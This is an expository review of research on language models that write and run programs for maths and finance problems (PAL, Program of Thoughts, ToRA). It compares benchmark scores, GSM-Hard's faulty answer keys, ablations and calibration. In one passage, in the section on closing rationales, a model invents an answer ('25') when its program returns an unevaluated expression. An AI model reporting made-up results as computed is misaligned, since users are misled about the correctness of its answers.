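Large numbers could hurt a chain of thought by making the arithmetic harder or by leading the model to set up the problem differently. Gao and colleagues compared the chains of thought for 25 questions in their original and large-number versions. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 of them, and they concluded that arithmetic was the main failure. In one question, which asks for the price of a bag after a 5% discount, the model sets out to take 95% of the marked price in both versions. It correctly gets \$133 when the marked price is \$140, but when the price is \$3,921,772.07 it gets \$3,730,654.07, which is about \$5,000 too much.

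The check is small, and the researchers judged the pairs generously. One pair they marked as identical concerns contact lenses at 10% off, but only the large-number solution applies the discount. They describe the nine other pairs as close paraphrases, but the one they print contains a new formulation error. The problem is about vegetable baskets with \$2 off each red one, and with large numbers the model subtracts $18 \times 2$ where it had earlier subtracted $3 \times 2$.

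A much larger test supports the conclusion for capable models but qualifies it for weak ones. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 GSM8K questions and made 50 variants of each question at each of six number ranges, from numbers with as many digits as the originals to numbers between one million and ten million. When a model's answer was wrong, GPT-4o translated its reasoning into Python without correcting it. If the program gave the right answer, the reasoning was sound and the model had made an arithmetic mistake or miscopied a number. Otherwise, they counted a logical error. A manual check of 200 cases agreed with this grading in 197.

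These are some of the error rates, in percent of all problems:

| Model | Logical, original size | Logical, millions | Arithmetic or copying, original size | Arithmetic or copying, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3 | 38.5 | 3.6 | 37.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

About nine tenths of the drop in GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance on large numbers is of a kind that an interpreter could mostly fix, but a good part of the drop for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, is not. Larger numbers hardly affected the reasoning model o3-mini, though Shrestha and colleagues tested it on only 100 problems per number size. Copying errors are a minor problem, but an interpreter can't fix them. If the number in the question is 1,337,042 and the program starts from 13,337,042, the answer will be wrong even if the calculation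 is correct. These errors occurred in 4 of 100 sampled responses from Qwen 2.5 7B with the largest numbers.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, cite these results as a reason to doubt that an interpreter is enough when numbers are large. Their own experiments used GSM-Symbolic, a set of GSM8K questions with changed names and numbers, in which the numbers turned out to be somewhat larger than the originals. Of 20 open models, 8 scored significantly differently on the changed questions. When the prompt asked for a Python function, the difference remained significant for only one of the eight, and barely. But with a reworded text prompt, the difference was also no longer significant for six of them, so the interpreter can't be the whole explanation.

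### What is wrong with GSM-Hard

A more basic problem is that some GSM-Hard questions no longer make sense. In one example from Gao and colleagues, a bumper-car rink has 75 cars in total, of which 9,318,738 are red, and the "correct" number of yellow cars is about minus 46.6 million.

Liao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *MARIO*, collected further cases and advised other researchers not to use the dataset until someone fixes it:

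- Farmer Brown has 3,016,226 animals, all chickens or cows, with 70 legs between them. The answer key gives 6,032,417 chickens, which requires minus 3,016,191 cows.
- Lori earns \$8 an hour and wants shoes for \$320 and a belt for \$3,021,379. The key says she must work 377,712.375 hours. A model that rounds up to 377,713 gets no credit.
- Three friends have caught 780,786 Pokémon between them, and the question asks how many Stan caught. The key says 147, the answer to the original question. The PAL program behind it had the old total, 339, written into its later lines, so changing the total at the top had no effect on the output. The equations for the new total give Stan a third of a Pokémon over a whole number.

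Liao and colleagues had an incentive to criticize GSM-Hard. Their own 7-billion-parameter model, which they trained to check results against common sense, scored 50.0% on it, below the 56.0% of a similar ToRA model. The cases they cite are still plainly errors, but they do not say how many of the 1,319 questions have such faults.

The way the answer key was made also somewhat favours PAL. A program can reach the right answer to the original question by a wrong method, and its output for the new number then enters the key as correct even if it is wrong. Another PAL program by the same model may well repeat the mistake and be marked correct. Gao and colleagues read 25 of the programs and found all of them correct, but a sample this small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%.

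None of this could plausibly produce a gap of 38 points. Codex would report a negative number of cars in a chain of thought, so the absurd questions did not put text at a particular disadvantage, and Shrestha and colleagues found the same steep rise in arithmetic errors with questions designed to avoid negative and fractional answers. The absolute scores were affected, however. Some of PAL's drop from 72.0% to 61.2% must come from answer keys like the one for Stan's Pokémon, so confusion caused by large numbers cannot explain all of it.

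### Financial questions

Company reports contain large numbers without anyone having to insert them. Chen and colleagues tested PoT on three sets of questions about such reports. They turned each table into plain text, with a vertical bar between columns and a new line for each row, and put it in the prompt with the surrounding text and the question. Scores are in percent:

| Dataset | Model | Chain-of-thought | PoT |
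|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | Codex | 40.4 | 64.5 |
| ConvFinQA | Codex | 45.6 | 64.6 |
| TATQA | Codex | 61.4 | 69.0 |
| FinQA | GPT-4 | 58.2 | 74.0 |

PoT's gains on FinQA and ConvFinQA are two to three times its 8.5-point gain on GSM8K, which fits the trouble Codex had with large numbers in text. Chen and colleagues accepted chain-of-thought answers on FinQA that were off by up to a tenth of a percent, so strict marking doesn't explain the gap. With voting, PoT reached 68.1% on FinQA, and chain-of-thought was still more than 20 points behind. The gain on TATQA was smaller, perhaps because some of its answers are words. PoT also helped GPT-4 more on FinQA, where it added almost 16 points, than on GSM8K, where it added only 5.2.

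By 2025, writing programs helped mainly on harder problems. *FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E and colleagues, 2025) grades problems by the length and complexity of their Python solutions. Its 238 hard problems need about ten operations each, and an answer must be within 0.2% of the correct value. GPT-4o scored 65.6% on these when it reasoned in text and 83.6% when it wrote programs. On the easy problems, which need about two operations, it scored 86.8% with text and 88.1% with programs.

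Reasoning models gained less from writing programs on the hard set, and the gains were uneven. OpenAI's o1 went from 81.1% to 89.1%. DeepSeek-R1 went from 83.2% to 85.3%, a difference of five problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, did slightly worse with programs on the hard problems and lost more than 8 points on the other problems.

Tang and colleagues also reviewed four older finance datasets and had to correct or clarify between 10% and 30% of the questions. They list FinQA and TATQA among the sources with such flaws, so the scores from 2022 are probably fairly noisy too.

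Programs help even less when the numbers are in images. *FinMMR* (2025) reports average scores of 37.64% with PoT and 36.20% with chain-of-thought on financial questions that combine text and images. Scores this low suggest that most failures happen before any calculation. Some reasoning models, including o1, also wrote long passages of text before the program they had been asked for, which used many tokens and blurred the distinction between the two methods.

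### PAL and PoT compared

On the same Codex model, PAL and PoT scored almost the same on GSM8K (72.0% and 71.6%) and GSM-Hard (61.2% and 61.8%). PoT was about 6 points ahead on SVAMP and on ASDiv, another collection of simple problems, and Chen and colleagues concluded that PoT is generally better.

The exemplars are a more likely cause than the method. For each dataset, Chen and colleagues wrote 10 to 20 exemplars and used a small validation set to pick the best four to eight. Gao and colleagues reused the questions from earlier chain-of-thought prompts so that a better choice of exemplars could not explain their gains. With only two exemplars in the prompt, PoT's score varied by as much as 7 points between random selections, though the spread narrowed with more exemplars.

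The two methods differ in scope. PoT added SymPy, the zero-shot version and the second stage in text, while PAL covered tasks outside mathematics, such as the penguin and date tasks. Both divide the work between model and interpreter in the same way, and it is useful that two groups tested this separately.

### Which part of the method helps

PAL changes several things at once. The model writes code, the code has descriptive names, the solution proceeds in steps, and an interpreter runs it. Gao and colleagues removed these one at a time on GSM8K:

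| Version | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Full PAL | 72.0 |
| Single-letter names, with comments | 69.0 |
| Single-letter names, no comments | 59.0 |
| One-line expression | 47.8 |
| Full program, but the model states the result | 23.2 |
| Answer only, no program | 19.7 |

The largest loss comes from removing the interpreter. In that version, the exemplars end with a line such as `ans = 9`, and the model has to work out the value itself. Even after writing a good program, the model scored 23.2%, only 3.5 points more than when it answered straight away.

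Chain-of-thought scores much higher, 65.6%, also without an interpreter, because the model writes down intermediate values before it answers. In the bakery problem, a model using chain-of-thought writes 132 before subtracting it from 200. In a program, it writes `loaves_sold = morning + afternoon` without computing the sum, so if it must state the final result itself, it has to work through every line with no intermediate values to look at. The experiment therefore shows that a program is nearly useless to these models without something to run it. It gives little evidence about whether code or prose is better for deciding what to compute.

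The other versions are more informative about that because they all keep the interpreter, so their losses must come from formulation or from code that fails to run. For the question about Shawn, who has five toys and gets two each from his mother and father, the one-line version is `return 5 + 2 + 2`, which Python evaluates as reliably as the longer program. But across GSM8K, limiting the solution to one line lowered the score by 24 points. Chen and colleagues found nearly the same drop, from 71.6% to 45.8%, when Codex had to write the final equation directly. Writing out steps helps the model decide what to compute, even when the interpreter does all the computing. LaMDA's failure with equation-only prompts is consistent with this.

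Meaningless variable names lowered PAL's score by about 13 points and PoT's by about 11. With single-letter names and no comments, PAL scored 59.0%, below the 63.1% for chain-of-thought in the same comparison, even though PAL had an interpreter. Adding comments such as "price of each bagel" restored most of the loss. So the model needs descriptive words in the program, and it matters less whether they are in the names or in comments. This is the best available support for the guess about `loaves_returned`, although neither group tested whether names prevent that kind of mistake. On SVAMP, where problems involve fewer quantities, PoT lost less than 2 points without meaningful names.

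### Models that write poor code

All of this assumes that the model can program. Gao and colleagues also tried PAL on three successive versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained mainly on ordinary text. These are their scores on GSM8K, in percent:

| Model | Chain-of-thought | PAL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 26.5 | 8.6 | −17.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | 46.9 | 65.8 | +18.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 65.3 | 69.8 | +4.5 |

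The weakest of these models got two thirds fewer answers right when it had to write programs. The next version gained 19 points by writing them, and the strongest gained less than 5. PAL helped most when a model could already write working code but still made many mistakes in text. Most open models of the time were weaker than that. Four that Chen and colleagues tried, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, solved between 8% and 13% of GSM8K with PoT.

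The pattern continues in later models, according to scores that Liao and colleagues collected. Code Llama, an open model from Meta with 34 billion parameters, rose from 29.6% on GSM8K when reasoning in text to 53.3% with PAL. ChatGPT fell from 80.8% to 78.6%, so programs no longer helped it with grade-school problems, but they still raised its score on the harder problems of MATH from 35.5% to 38.7%.

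## Choosing between text and code, and finding the errors a program hides

PAL raised ChatGPT's score on competition problems but lowered it on grade-school ones, so writing a program is not always better than reasoning in text. The better choice depends on how much calculation the solution needs and how likely the model is to make a new mistake when it turns the problem into code.

### Solutions too long to write out

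Suppose a solution has to check every whole number from 1 to 10 million. In Python the loop takes two lines:

```python
for i in range(1, 10_000_001):
    check(i)
```

With a definition of `check`, that is a few dozen tokens. A model working in text has to write out each check, which would take 10 million tokens even at one token per number. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) used a limit of 16,384 tokens in its experiments, about 610 times fewer. Better arithmetic does not help, because the model would still have to write out every check.

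Lin and Xu turn this into a theorem. The support of a model is the set of trajectories it could produce for a problem $x$, meaning those with $p(y \mid x) > 0$. That set is too generous to be useful, since a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string. So they group trajectories that carry out the same algorithm into a class $[y]$, which they call a strategy, and add a token budget $B$. A strategy is in the feasible support of model $M$ if at least one way of writing it fits:

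$$\exists\, y' \in [y] \ \text{ such that } \ M(y' \mid x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \text{cost}(y') \le B$$

The cost counts the prompt, the model's own text, and everything that passes to and from the interpreter.

The theorem is that for any budget $B$, once problems are large enough, a model with an interpreter has a strictly larger feasible support than the same model without one. (The printed version fixes the problem size before the budget, but the proof needs the opposite order.) The model can ignore the interpreter, so it keeps every strategy that works in text. If the written-out steps of an algorithm grow with the problem, they exceed $B$ once the problem is large enough, while the program stays about the same length.

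The argument compares particular strategies, so text may still reach the same answer another way. To count the multiples of 7 up to 10 million, a program can test every number, which text cannot do, but a text solution can divide by 7 and get 1,428,571 in one line. The theorem also ignores running time. A loop of $10^{18}$ steps is as short to write as one of $10^7$, but at 10 million steps a second it would take about 3,000 years. The input has to be short too. One of Lin and Xu's examples solves a system of 1,000 equations with a single library call, but the program is short only if the million coefficients are already in a file or follow a rule. Finally, the condition $M(y' \mid x) > 0$ allows a program that the model would write once in a billion attempts.

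Lin and Xu also prove a version with no token budget, using an idealized function that returns a random string of $m$ bits. A model that cannot call the function has to guess, and succeeds with probability $2^{-m}$. Python, however, computes ordinary functions, which a model could work through in text given enough tokens, so the practical case for code depends on the token budget.

For the experiments, they trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, by RL with a Python interpreter. They compared it with the original Qwen3-8B reasoning in text, on two years of AIME and on the 512 hardest problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad collection, that a program could grade. Scores are in percent:

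| Test | pass@1, text | pass@1, with interpreter | pass@256, text | pass@256, with interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9 | 51.3 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

At 256 attempts the AIME gaps are only two and three problems, so the Omni-MATH result matters more. On Omni-MATH, 15.4% of problems were solved only by the model with an interpreter, and 1.8% only by the text model. Under the theory the second figure would be zero, because a model with an interpreter can always answer without it.

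The comparison is flawed because only the model with the interpreter had the extra RL training. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only model by RL, but the pass@k figures don't include it, so the interpreter's effect can't be separated from that of the training. Lin and Xu cite earlier work in which RL on text improved the score on the first attempt but not over hundreds of attempts. If that holds here, most of the gap at 256 attempts comes from the interpreter.

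They also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how readily each Omni-MATH problem can be solved with a standard algorithm. As expected, the interpreter helped most on the problems with the highest ratings, but it still gave an advantage of about 9 points at pass@256 on those with the lowest.

### Which problems gain from a program

Few everyday problems need 10 million steps. For shorter ones, the best evidence comes from running the same model both ways. Gou and colleagues list these scores, in percent, as baselines for ToRA:

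| Test | ChatGPT, text | ChatGPT, PAL | GPT-4, text | GPT-4, PAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAWPS | 94.6 | 89.4 | 97.6 | 97.7 |
| ASDiv | 87.3 | 81.0 | 91.3 | 92.6 |
| SVAMP | 83.0 | 77.8 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| GSM8K | 80.8 | 78.6 | 92.0 | 94.2 |
| TabMWP | 69.1 | 79.9 | 67.1 | 95.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 55.9 | 67.6 | 64.7 | 77.6 |
| MATH | 35.5 | 38.7 | 42.5 | 51.8 |

Switching from text to code lowered ChatGPT's scores by 2 to 6 points on the four sets with easy numbers and raised them on the other three, while GPT-4 gained on all seven. An interpreter can only fix arithmetic errors, and on MAWPS those accounted for at most 5.4 points of ChatGPT's score. A model can also misread the problem or write faulty code when it writes a program. GPT-4 made fewer of these mistakes, so they offset little of its gain from accurate arithmetic. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters was more like ChatGPT. It lost 2.6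 points on GSM8K and gained 14 on GSM-Hard.

How much programs help depends on the kind of mathematics as well as the size of the numbers. In Program of Thoughts, Chen and colleagues sorted the AQuA algebra questions into types by hand. Programs helped Codex most with linear and polynomial equations, symbolic problems, combinatorics, and problems that repeat a step many times. On plain arithmetic, probability and geometry, text and programs did about equally well. The gain on equations makes sense, because a program can pass them to SymPy, while a text solution has to solve them line by line. But AQuA's test set has only about 250 questions, so some types must contain very few.

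A later comparison covers tasks outside school mathematics. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, told GPT-4o to answer entirely in text or entirely in code, with no exemplars. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

| Task | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying numbers | 38 | 100 |
| Letters in words | 71 | 100 |
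| Path planning | 44 | 71 |
| GSM-Hard | 80 | 82 |
| MATH, geometry | 73 | 68 |
| Logical deduction | 91 | 79 |
| Blocksworld (planning how to stack blocks) | 52 | 40 |
| Dates | 88 | 64 |
| BoxLift (assigning robots to lift boxes) | 57 | 30 |

Each task had roughly 300 trials, too few to separate the methods in the GSM-Hard and geometry rows. A program could in principle solve all of these tasks, but GPT-4o often couldn't write it. A BoxLift program has to check constraints, search for a good plan and simulate the result. In one published example, the program ran forever, while the text answer to the same problem was at least partly right.

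The date task gives a reason not to use a fixed rule for choosing between text and code. PAL raised Codex's score on it by 11 points in 2022, but two years later using code lowered GPT-4o's score by 24 points. GPT-4o was far better than Codex at working out dates in text, and it had no exemplars showing how to use Python's calendar functions.

*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng et al., 2026) tested whether code helps because the model writes it or because a computer runs it. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted 1,113 problems of 40 types, such as sorting, graph search and long arithmetic. They reasoned in words, wrote a program and traced it in words, or had Python run that same program. Accuracy was 17.2% with reasoning in words, 17.4% with tracing and 48.8% with Python.

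Even when a program was right, the models traced it to the right answer only about a third of the time. In 1.6% of attempts, tracing gave the right answer and Python did not. So on algorithmic problems, code is worth writing because an interpreter can run it. It is harder to tell from this experiment whether models formulate problems better in code than in words, because so many solutions failed during the calculation that a modest difference in formulation would be hard to detect.

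A program can also be too complicated for the model that writes it. Despite its title, *When Do Program-of-Thought Works for Reasoning?* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied training data, not the choice between text and code. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 61,000 problems with programs and scored each program's complexity by its size, nesting, branches and loops. They then fine-tuned LLaMA models on 1,700 examples of low, medium or high complexity. Programs of medium complexity gave the best results on four sets of word problems, although the difference almost disappeared at 65 billion parameters.

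### Leaving the choice to the model

Neither text nor code is better for every problem, so some systems let the model choose. OpenAI's Code Interpreter, for example, lets a model decide when to run Python. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose badly when multiplying. It correctly multiplied small numbers in text and very large ones with code, but for numbers in between it used text too often and frequently got the answer wrong. Its overall success rate was 84%, compared with 100% when the prompt required code. The weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini both scored 100% because they switched to code as soon as the numbers were slightly awkward.

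These particular mistakes are dated, because the best models of 2026 multiply 20-digit numbers correctly in text. But any model has some range of problems where it succeeds often enough to skip using a tool, even though it makes enough mistakes to need one.

A model can also choose code and still work out the solution in text. In the Game of 24, a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to make 24. With four numbers there are at most $4! \times 4^3 \times 5 = 7{,}680$ expressions, which a program can try in a moment. Given 1, 4, 6 and 12, GPT-3.5 wrote such a search. GPT-4o-mini used Python only to check the arithmetic of its guesses. It tried $(6 \times 4) - (12 - 1)$, ran code that showed the result isn't 24, and guessed again. One correct solution is $12 \times (6 - 4) \times 1$.

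The prompt can determine which kind of program a model writes. GPT-4o solved 23% of these puzzles in text but 5% when told simply to use code. It solved 88% with a longer set of instructions from AutoGen, a framework for building agents. On several other tasks, it scored worse with those instructions than in plain text.

The researchers then compared ways of choosing, across all 14 tasks and six models. They divided each score by the best score any method achieved on that task, and averaged the results:

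| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always text | 73.9 |
| Always code | 77.2 |
| Model rates its confidence in each medium and uses the higher | 69.4 |
| Model answers in both, then combines the answers | 79.5 |

Asking models to rate themselves did worse than always using text or always using code. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 75.2 with self-rating and 93.3 when it always used code. Answering with both text and code was the best method on average and beat either one alone for four of the six models, but it uses at least twice as many tokens.

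### Programs that run and are wrong

A Python interpreter stops when code breaks the language's rules. It has no access to the question, so it will still run valid code that sets up the problem incorrectly.

Suppose a company report gives revenue of \$2.4 million for 2022 and \$3.0 million for 2023, and the question asks for the growth rate. The correct program computes $(3.0 - 2.4)/2.4$, or 25%. A program that divides by 3.0 instead prints 20%, and one that mistakenly takes \$2.0 million from the 2021 column as the starting revenue prints 50%. All three programs run without crashing and print a reasonable-looking answer.

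Chen and colleagues read 198 wrong answers that Codex gave with PoT to numerical questions from TAT-QA, the set of questions about company reports:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong values, such as a figure from the wrong place | 47% |
| Wrong logic | 33% |
| Both | 15% |
| The answer was in fact correct | 5% |

At least one wrong value appeared in 62% of the cases. On grade-school problems, LaMDA's failures more often came from misunderstanding the situation or skipping a step. A school problem has three or four numbers, and nearly all of them are needed, but a financial table has dozens, most of them irrelevant to any one question.

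*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that code which runs but has faulty logic can lower a reasoning model's performance, while code that fails to run can still lead to a correct solution, because the error message prompts the model to revise its work. The model can only do this if it sees the message, which it doesn't in PAL.

The problem is still open in much larger systems. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through code, lists among its open problems verifying what a program means, not just whether it executes.

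### Checks, and what they miss

Someone who has a program's answer and wants to know whether to trust it has a few cheap options. Each one catches some formulation errors and misses others:

| Check | Example of an error it catches | Example of an error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution: put the answer back into the question | Growth of 20% on \$2.4 million gives \$2.88 million, not \$3.0 million | Growth of 50% on the wrong starting figure, \$2.0 million, does give \$3.0 million |
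| Units: carry them through every line | Multiplying 4 feet by 6 inches to count pieces of wire | Subtracting returned loaves instead of adding them, since both are loaves |
| Small cases: run the program on an input simple enough to solve by hand | A loop that stops one number too early | A fault that appears only with large numbers |
| Second method: solve the problem by another route and compare | A slip in one of the two routes | A misreading that both routes start from |

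Substitution works best on equations. Putting the answer back into the program's equation confirms that the program solved it correctly, but checking that it was the right equation requires testing the answer against the wording of the question. Some answers, such as a count of arrangements, can't be checked by substitution.

The small-case check would have exposed the GSM-Hard program about Stan's Pokémon, whose output stayed the same when the total at the top changed. But it can't find every fault. Ordinary division in Python keeps only about 16 digits, so a program can pass every test with small numbers and still return a wrong last digit when the numbers are long.

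None of the four is good at catching a value taken from the wrong column, which was the most common fault on TAT-QA. To catch this error, the reader has to compare each number in the program with the source. PAL and PoT make this fairly easy because their programs usually list the inputs at the top.

### What agreement between programs is worth

Another common check is to run the model several times and see how often the answers agree. This is useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% agreement are right about 80% of the time.

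Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues (2023), in *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know*, measured this for chain-of-thought and PAL. They took a majority vote over ten solutions to each problem and used the winning answer's share as the model's confidence. Then they sorted the problems into buckets $B_m$ by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

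Here $n$ is the number of problems, and acc and conf are the average accuracy and confidence in a bucket. A model that is 80% confident on every problem and right on 60% of them has a calibration error of 0.2.

PAL had the lower error in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, including all ten with OpenAI's models. For text-davinci-003, the error fell from 0.15 to 0.07 on GSM-Hard and from 0.29 to 0.02 on object counting. With Llama 2, PAL had the lower error in only five of ten combinations, and the 70-billion-parameter version's error on date problems rose from 0.09 to 0.18. Higher accuracy doesn't explain all of the benefit for OpenAI's models, because PAL still lowered their error by about 0.10 in a statistical model that controlled for accuracy. The same analysis found no detectable effect for Llama 2.

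Kabra and colleagues link the improvement to lower variety among the samples. Programs for the same problem resemble each other more than chains of thought do, because they start by storing the inputs and end by returning a result, and only the middle varies much. In most settings, the method with more similar samples and fewer distinct answers was also better calibrated.

That similarity can also hide errors. If all ten programs for the bakery problem subtract the returned loaves, they agree 100% on the wrong answer, 62. Calibration is an average over many problems, so a model can be well calibrated even if its programs agree on wrong answers to some of them. Disagreement between programs is therefore a good reason to suspect an error, but agreement is only weak evidence that the model read the question correctly.

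### Computing an answer instead of deriving it

A program can also give the right answer without establishing that it is right. One of Lin and Xu's problems concerns polygons with $m$ sides of length $a$ and $n$ sides of a different length $b$, which fit inside a circle of radius $a+b$. The question is how many pairs $(m, n)$ are possible with both numbers at most 100. The model set $x = a/(a+b)$ and derived the condition

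$$m \arcsin\frac{x}{2} + n \arcsin\frac{1-x}{2} = \pi$$

It then wrote a program that went through all 10,000 pairs. For each pair, the program looked for a solution on either side of $x = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $a$ and $b$ are equal, by testing whether the difference between the two sides of the equation changed sign across the interval. The count was 940, which is correct.

A change of sign between the two ends proves that a solution exists, but there can be a solution without one, because a curve can dip below zero and come back up between the ends. That never happens for this equation, but the model's output included no proof or mention of this.

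Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this kind of substitution tool-induced myopia. They don't count using code just for arithmetic, only using it in place of an argument that the solution needs. They collected 1,679 competition problems for which an AI judge considered Python helpful but not sufficient, and ran seven models on 1,000 of them with and without an interpreter. To compare the reasoning, they looked only at solutions with correct answers. GPT-5 chose the better of two solutions and counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing. These are some of the results, in percent:

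| Model | Correct, text | Correct, with interpreter | Steps missing, text | Steps missing, with interpreter | Judge preferred text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 45.7 | 49.9 | 58.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 45.5 | 47.6 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 38.8 | 43.8 | 56.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 50.9 | 52.8 | 41.3 |
| Average of seven | 37.8 | 43.3 | 46.2 | 48.8 | 52.4 |

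The interpreter added 5.5 points of accuracy on average, and the decline in reasoning was slight. The judge's preferences were close to even. A missing step isn't necessarily a fault, since a valid solution can use different steps from the reference. Claude Opus 4 used the interpreter on 99.8% of the problems, and the judge usually preferred the solutions it wrote with the interpreter.

The types of error changed more clearly. With an interpreter, nearly all the models made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more errors of logic, such as unjustified steps and unsupported assumptions. Solutions with more tool calls also did worse relative to their text versions, but models may make more calls on harder problems, so this doesn't show that the calls were the cause. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also found that 54% of the solutions they read used computation in place of reasoning, but they read only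 70 that their automatic measures had marked as the most suspicious, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate among solutions in general.

How much this matters depends on what the solution is for. If someone only needs a number, a search that covers every case is a good method. If the search stops at some limit, or the reader needs to know why the answer holds, the missing argument is a gap that a test of final answers will not reveal.

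Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. First, they added a sentence to the prompt instructing the model to treat code results only as hints. The judge preferred the resulting solutions to those of the unmodified GPT-4.1 with an interpreter in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Second, they fine-tuned the model on pairs of solutions, one that reasoned from the code's output and one that relied on it too heavily. This raised accuracy slightly, to 27.6%, and cut the share of missing steps from 49.9% to 46.6%. However, a separate model that scores individual steps rated the fine-tuned model's solutions lower than the original's, at 83.3% against 85.9%.

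## Alternating text and code within one solution

Unlike PAL, tool-integrated reasoning (TIR) returns each program's output to the model, which can then reject an impossible result or repair a program that crashed.

### The loop

In Gou and colleagues' ToRA algorithm, the model alternates between rationales and programs until a rationale contains a final answer in a marked box. When the model writes the marker that opens an output block, software pauses generation, runs the program and inserts the output or error message. Their experiments allowed at most three rounds, each consisting of a rationale, a program and its output.

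If the model runs a third program, the solution ends with that program's output and has no closing rationale. In one failed solution to a MATH problem, the third program crashed, and the grading software treated the error message as the model's answer.

### A rectangle with a negative width

Suppose a rectangle is 3 cm longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square cm, and the question asks for its width $w$. Then

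$$w(w+3) = 40, \quad\text{or}\quad (w+8)(w-5) = 0$$

SymPy's `solve` function returns `[-8, 5]`. Both numbers solve the equation, but only 5 can be a width. If a PAL program prints only the first root, its answer is −8. In TIR, the model reads both roots and can then write that a width must be positive and that the answer is 5 cm.

Declaring $w$ to be positive in the program would also have worked, since SymPy would then return only 5. If the model omits this declaration, it can still correct the result in the closing rationale.

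The loop also allows for repairs. Here is a version with two tool calls, leaving out the lines that load SymPy and define `w`:

- $r_1$: If the width is $w$, the length is $w + 3$, so $w(w+3) = 40$.
- $a_1$: `print(solve(w*(w + 3) = 40, w))`
- $o_1$: `SyntaxError: expression cannot contain assignment`
- $r_2$: Python does not accept an equation written this way. `solve` needs an expression that equals zero, so I will subtract 40.
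- $a_2$: `print(solve(w*(w + 3) - 40, w))`
- $o_2$: `[-8, 5]`
- $r_3$: A width cannot be negative, so the rectangle is 5 cm wide.

The model still has to interpret the message. Python's full message suggests `==`, which would not work either. In SymPy, `==` tests whether two expressions have the same form, so `solve` would receive `False` instead of an equation.

### Repairs and closing rationales in practice

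One of ToRA's published solutions finds the smallest possible sum of two perfect squares that differ by 133. The first program ran without an error but returned a formula with an unknown in it. The model wrote that this was wrong and tried another method. It factored 133 in text as $1 \times 133$ and $7 \times 19$, and found that $13^2$ and $6^2$ have the smaller sum. The second program only had to add 169 and 36 to get 205.

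Other repairs failed. In the solution that gave an error message as its answer, the first program used the name `x` for both an algebraic symbol and a loop counter, which caused a type error. The model misdiagnosed the error and repeated the faulty line in its second program.

Closing rationales can also miss errors or add new ones. In one problem, the task was to find the smallest multiple of 13 above 500. A ToRA program returned 513, and the model gave that as the answer, though a single division would have shown that 513 is not a multiple of 13. The correct answer was 507. On a problem about complex numbers, the program returned an expression that it had not evaluated, and the model made up the answer 25. The correct answer was 87.

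Gou and colleagues list one doubtful solution as a success. The problem is to compute an infinite sum, which equals $\tfrac{1}{2}$. SymPy returned the sum unevaluated, and the model wrote that the sum had no simple value and gave the unevaluated sum as its answer. The grading software presumably accepted this because the sum is equal to $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

### Three formats, the same amount of data

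Gou and colleagues compared formats by training LLaMA-2 models on equal amounts of MATH data written as text only, programs only, or text with programs (TIR). TIR beat text by 29.0 points and programs by 6.7. When they prompted GPT-4 instead of training it, TIR beat text by 19.1 points and programs by 9.8.

Programs alone therefore beat text alone by 22.3 points for LLaMA-2 and 9.3 for GPT-4. Most of LLaMA-2's improvement came from having an interpreter, with a smaller gain from adding text to the programs, while the two contributed about equally for GPT-4.

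The comparison between TIR and text for GPT-4 is less reliable than the others. The text score of 42.5% comes from other researchers' published tests. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*, list a chain-of-thought score of 50.4% for GPT-4 on the same benchmark. With that score, the lead of TIR, at 61.6%, shrinks from about 19 points to about 11.

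### Which subjects need the rationale

Gou and colleagues also break down the effect of rationales by subject. These are MATH scores for the 70-billion-parameter model, in percent:

| Subject | Text and code, with shaping | Text and code, no shaping | Code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precalculus | 30.4 | 28.9 | 14.7 |
| Intermediate algebra | 37.1 | 33.8 | 26.7 |
| Geometry | 30.1 | 27.1 | 20.3 |
| Algebra | 66.6 | 64.2 | 57.6 |
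| Number theory | 54.6 | 53.0 | 48.9 |
| Prealgebra | 64.9 | 62.2 | 59.8 |
| Counting and probability | 40.3 | 38.0 | 39.2 |
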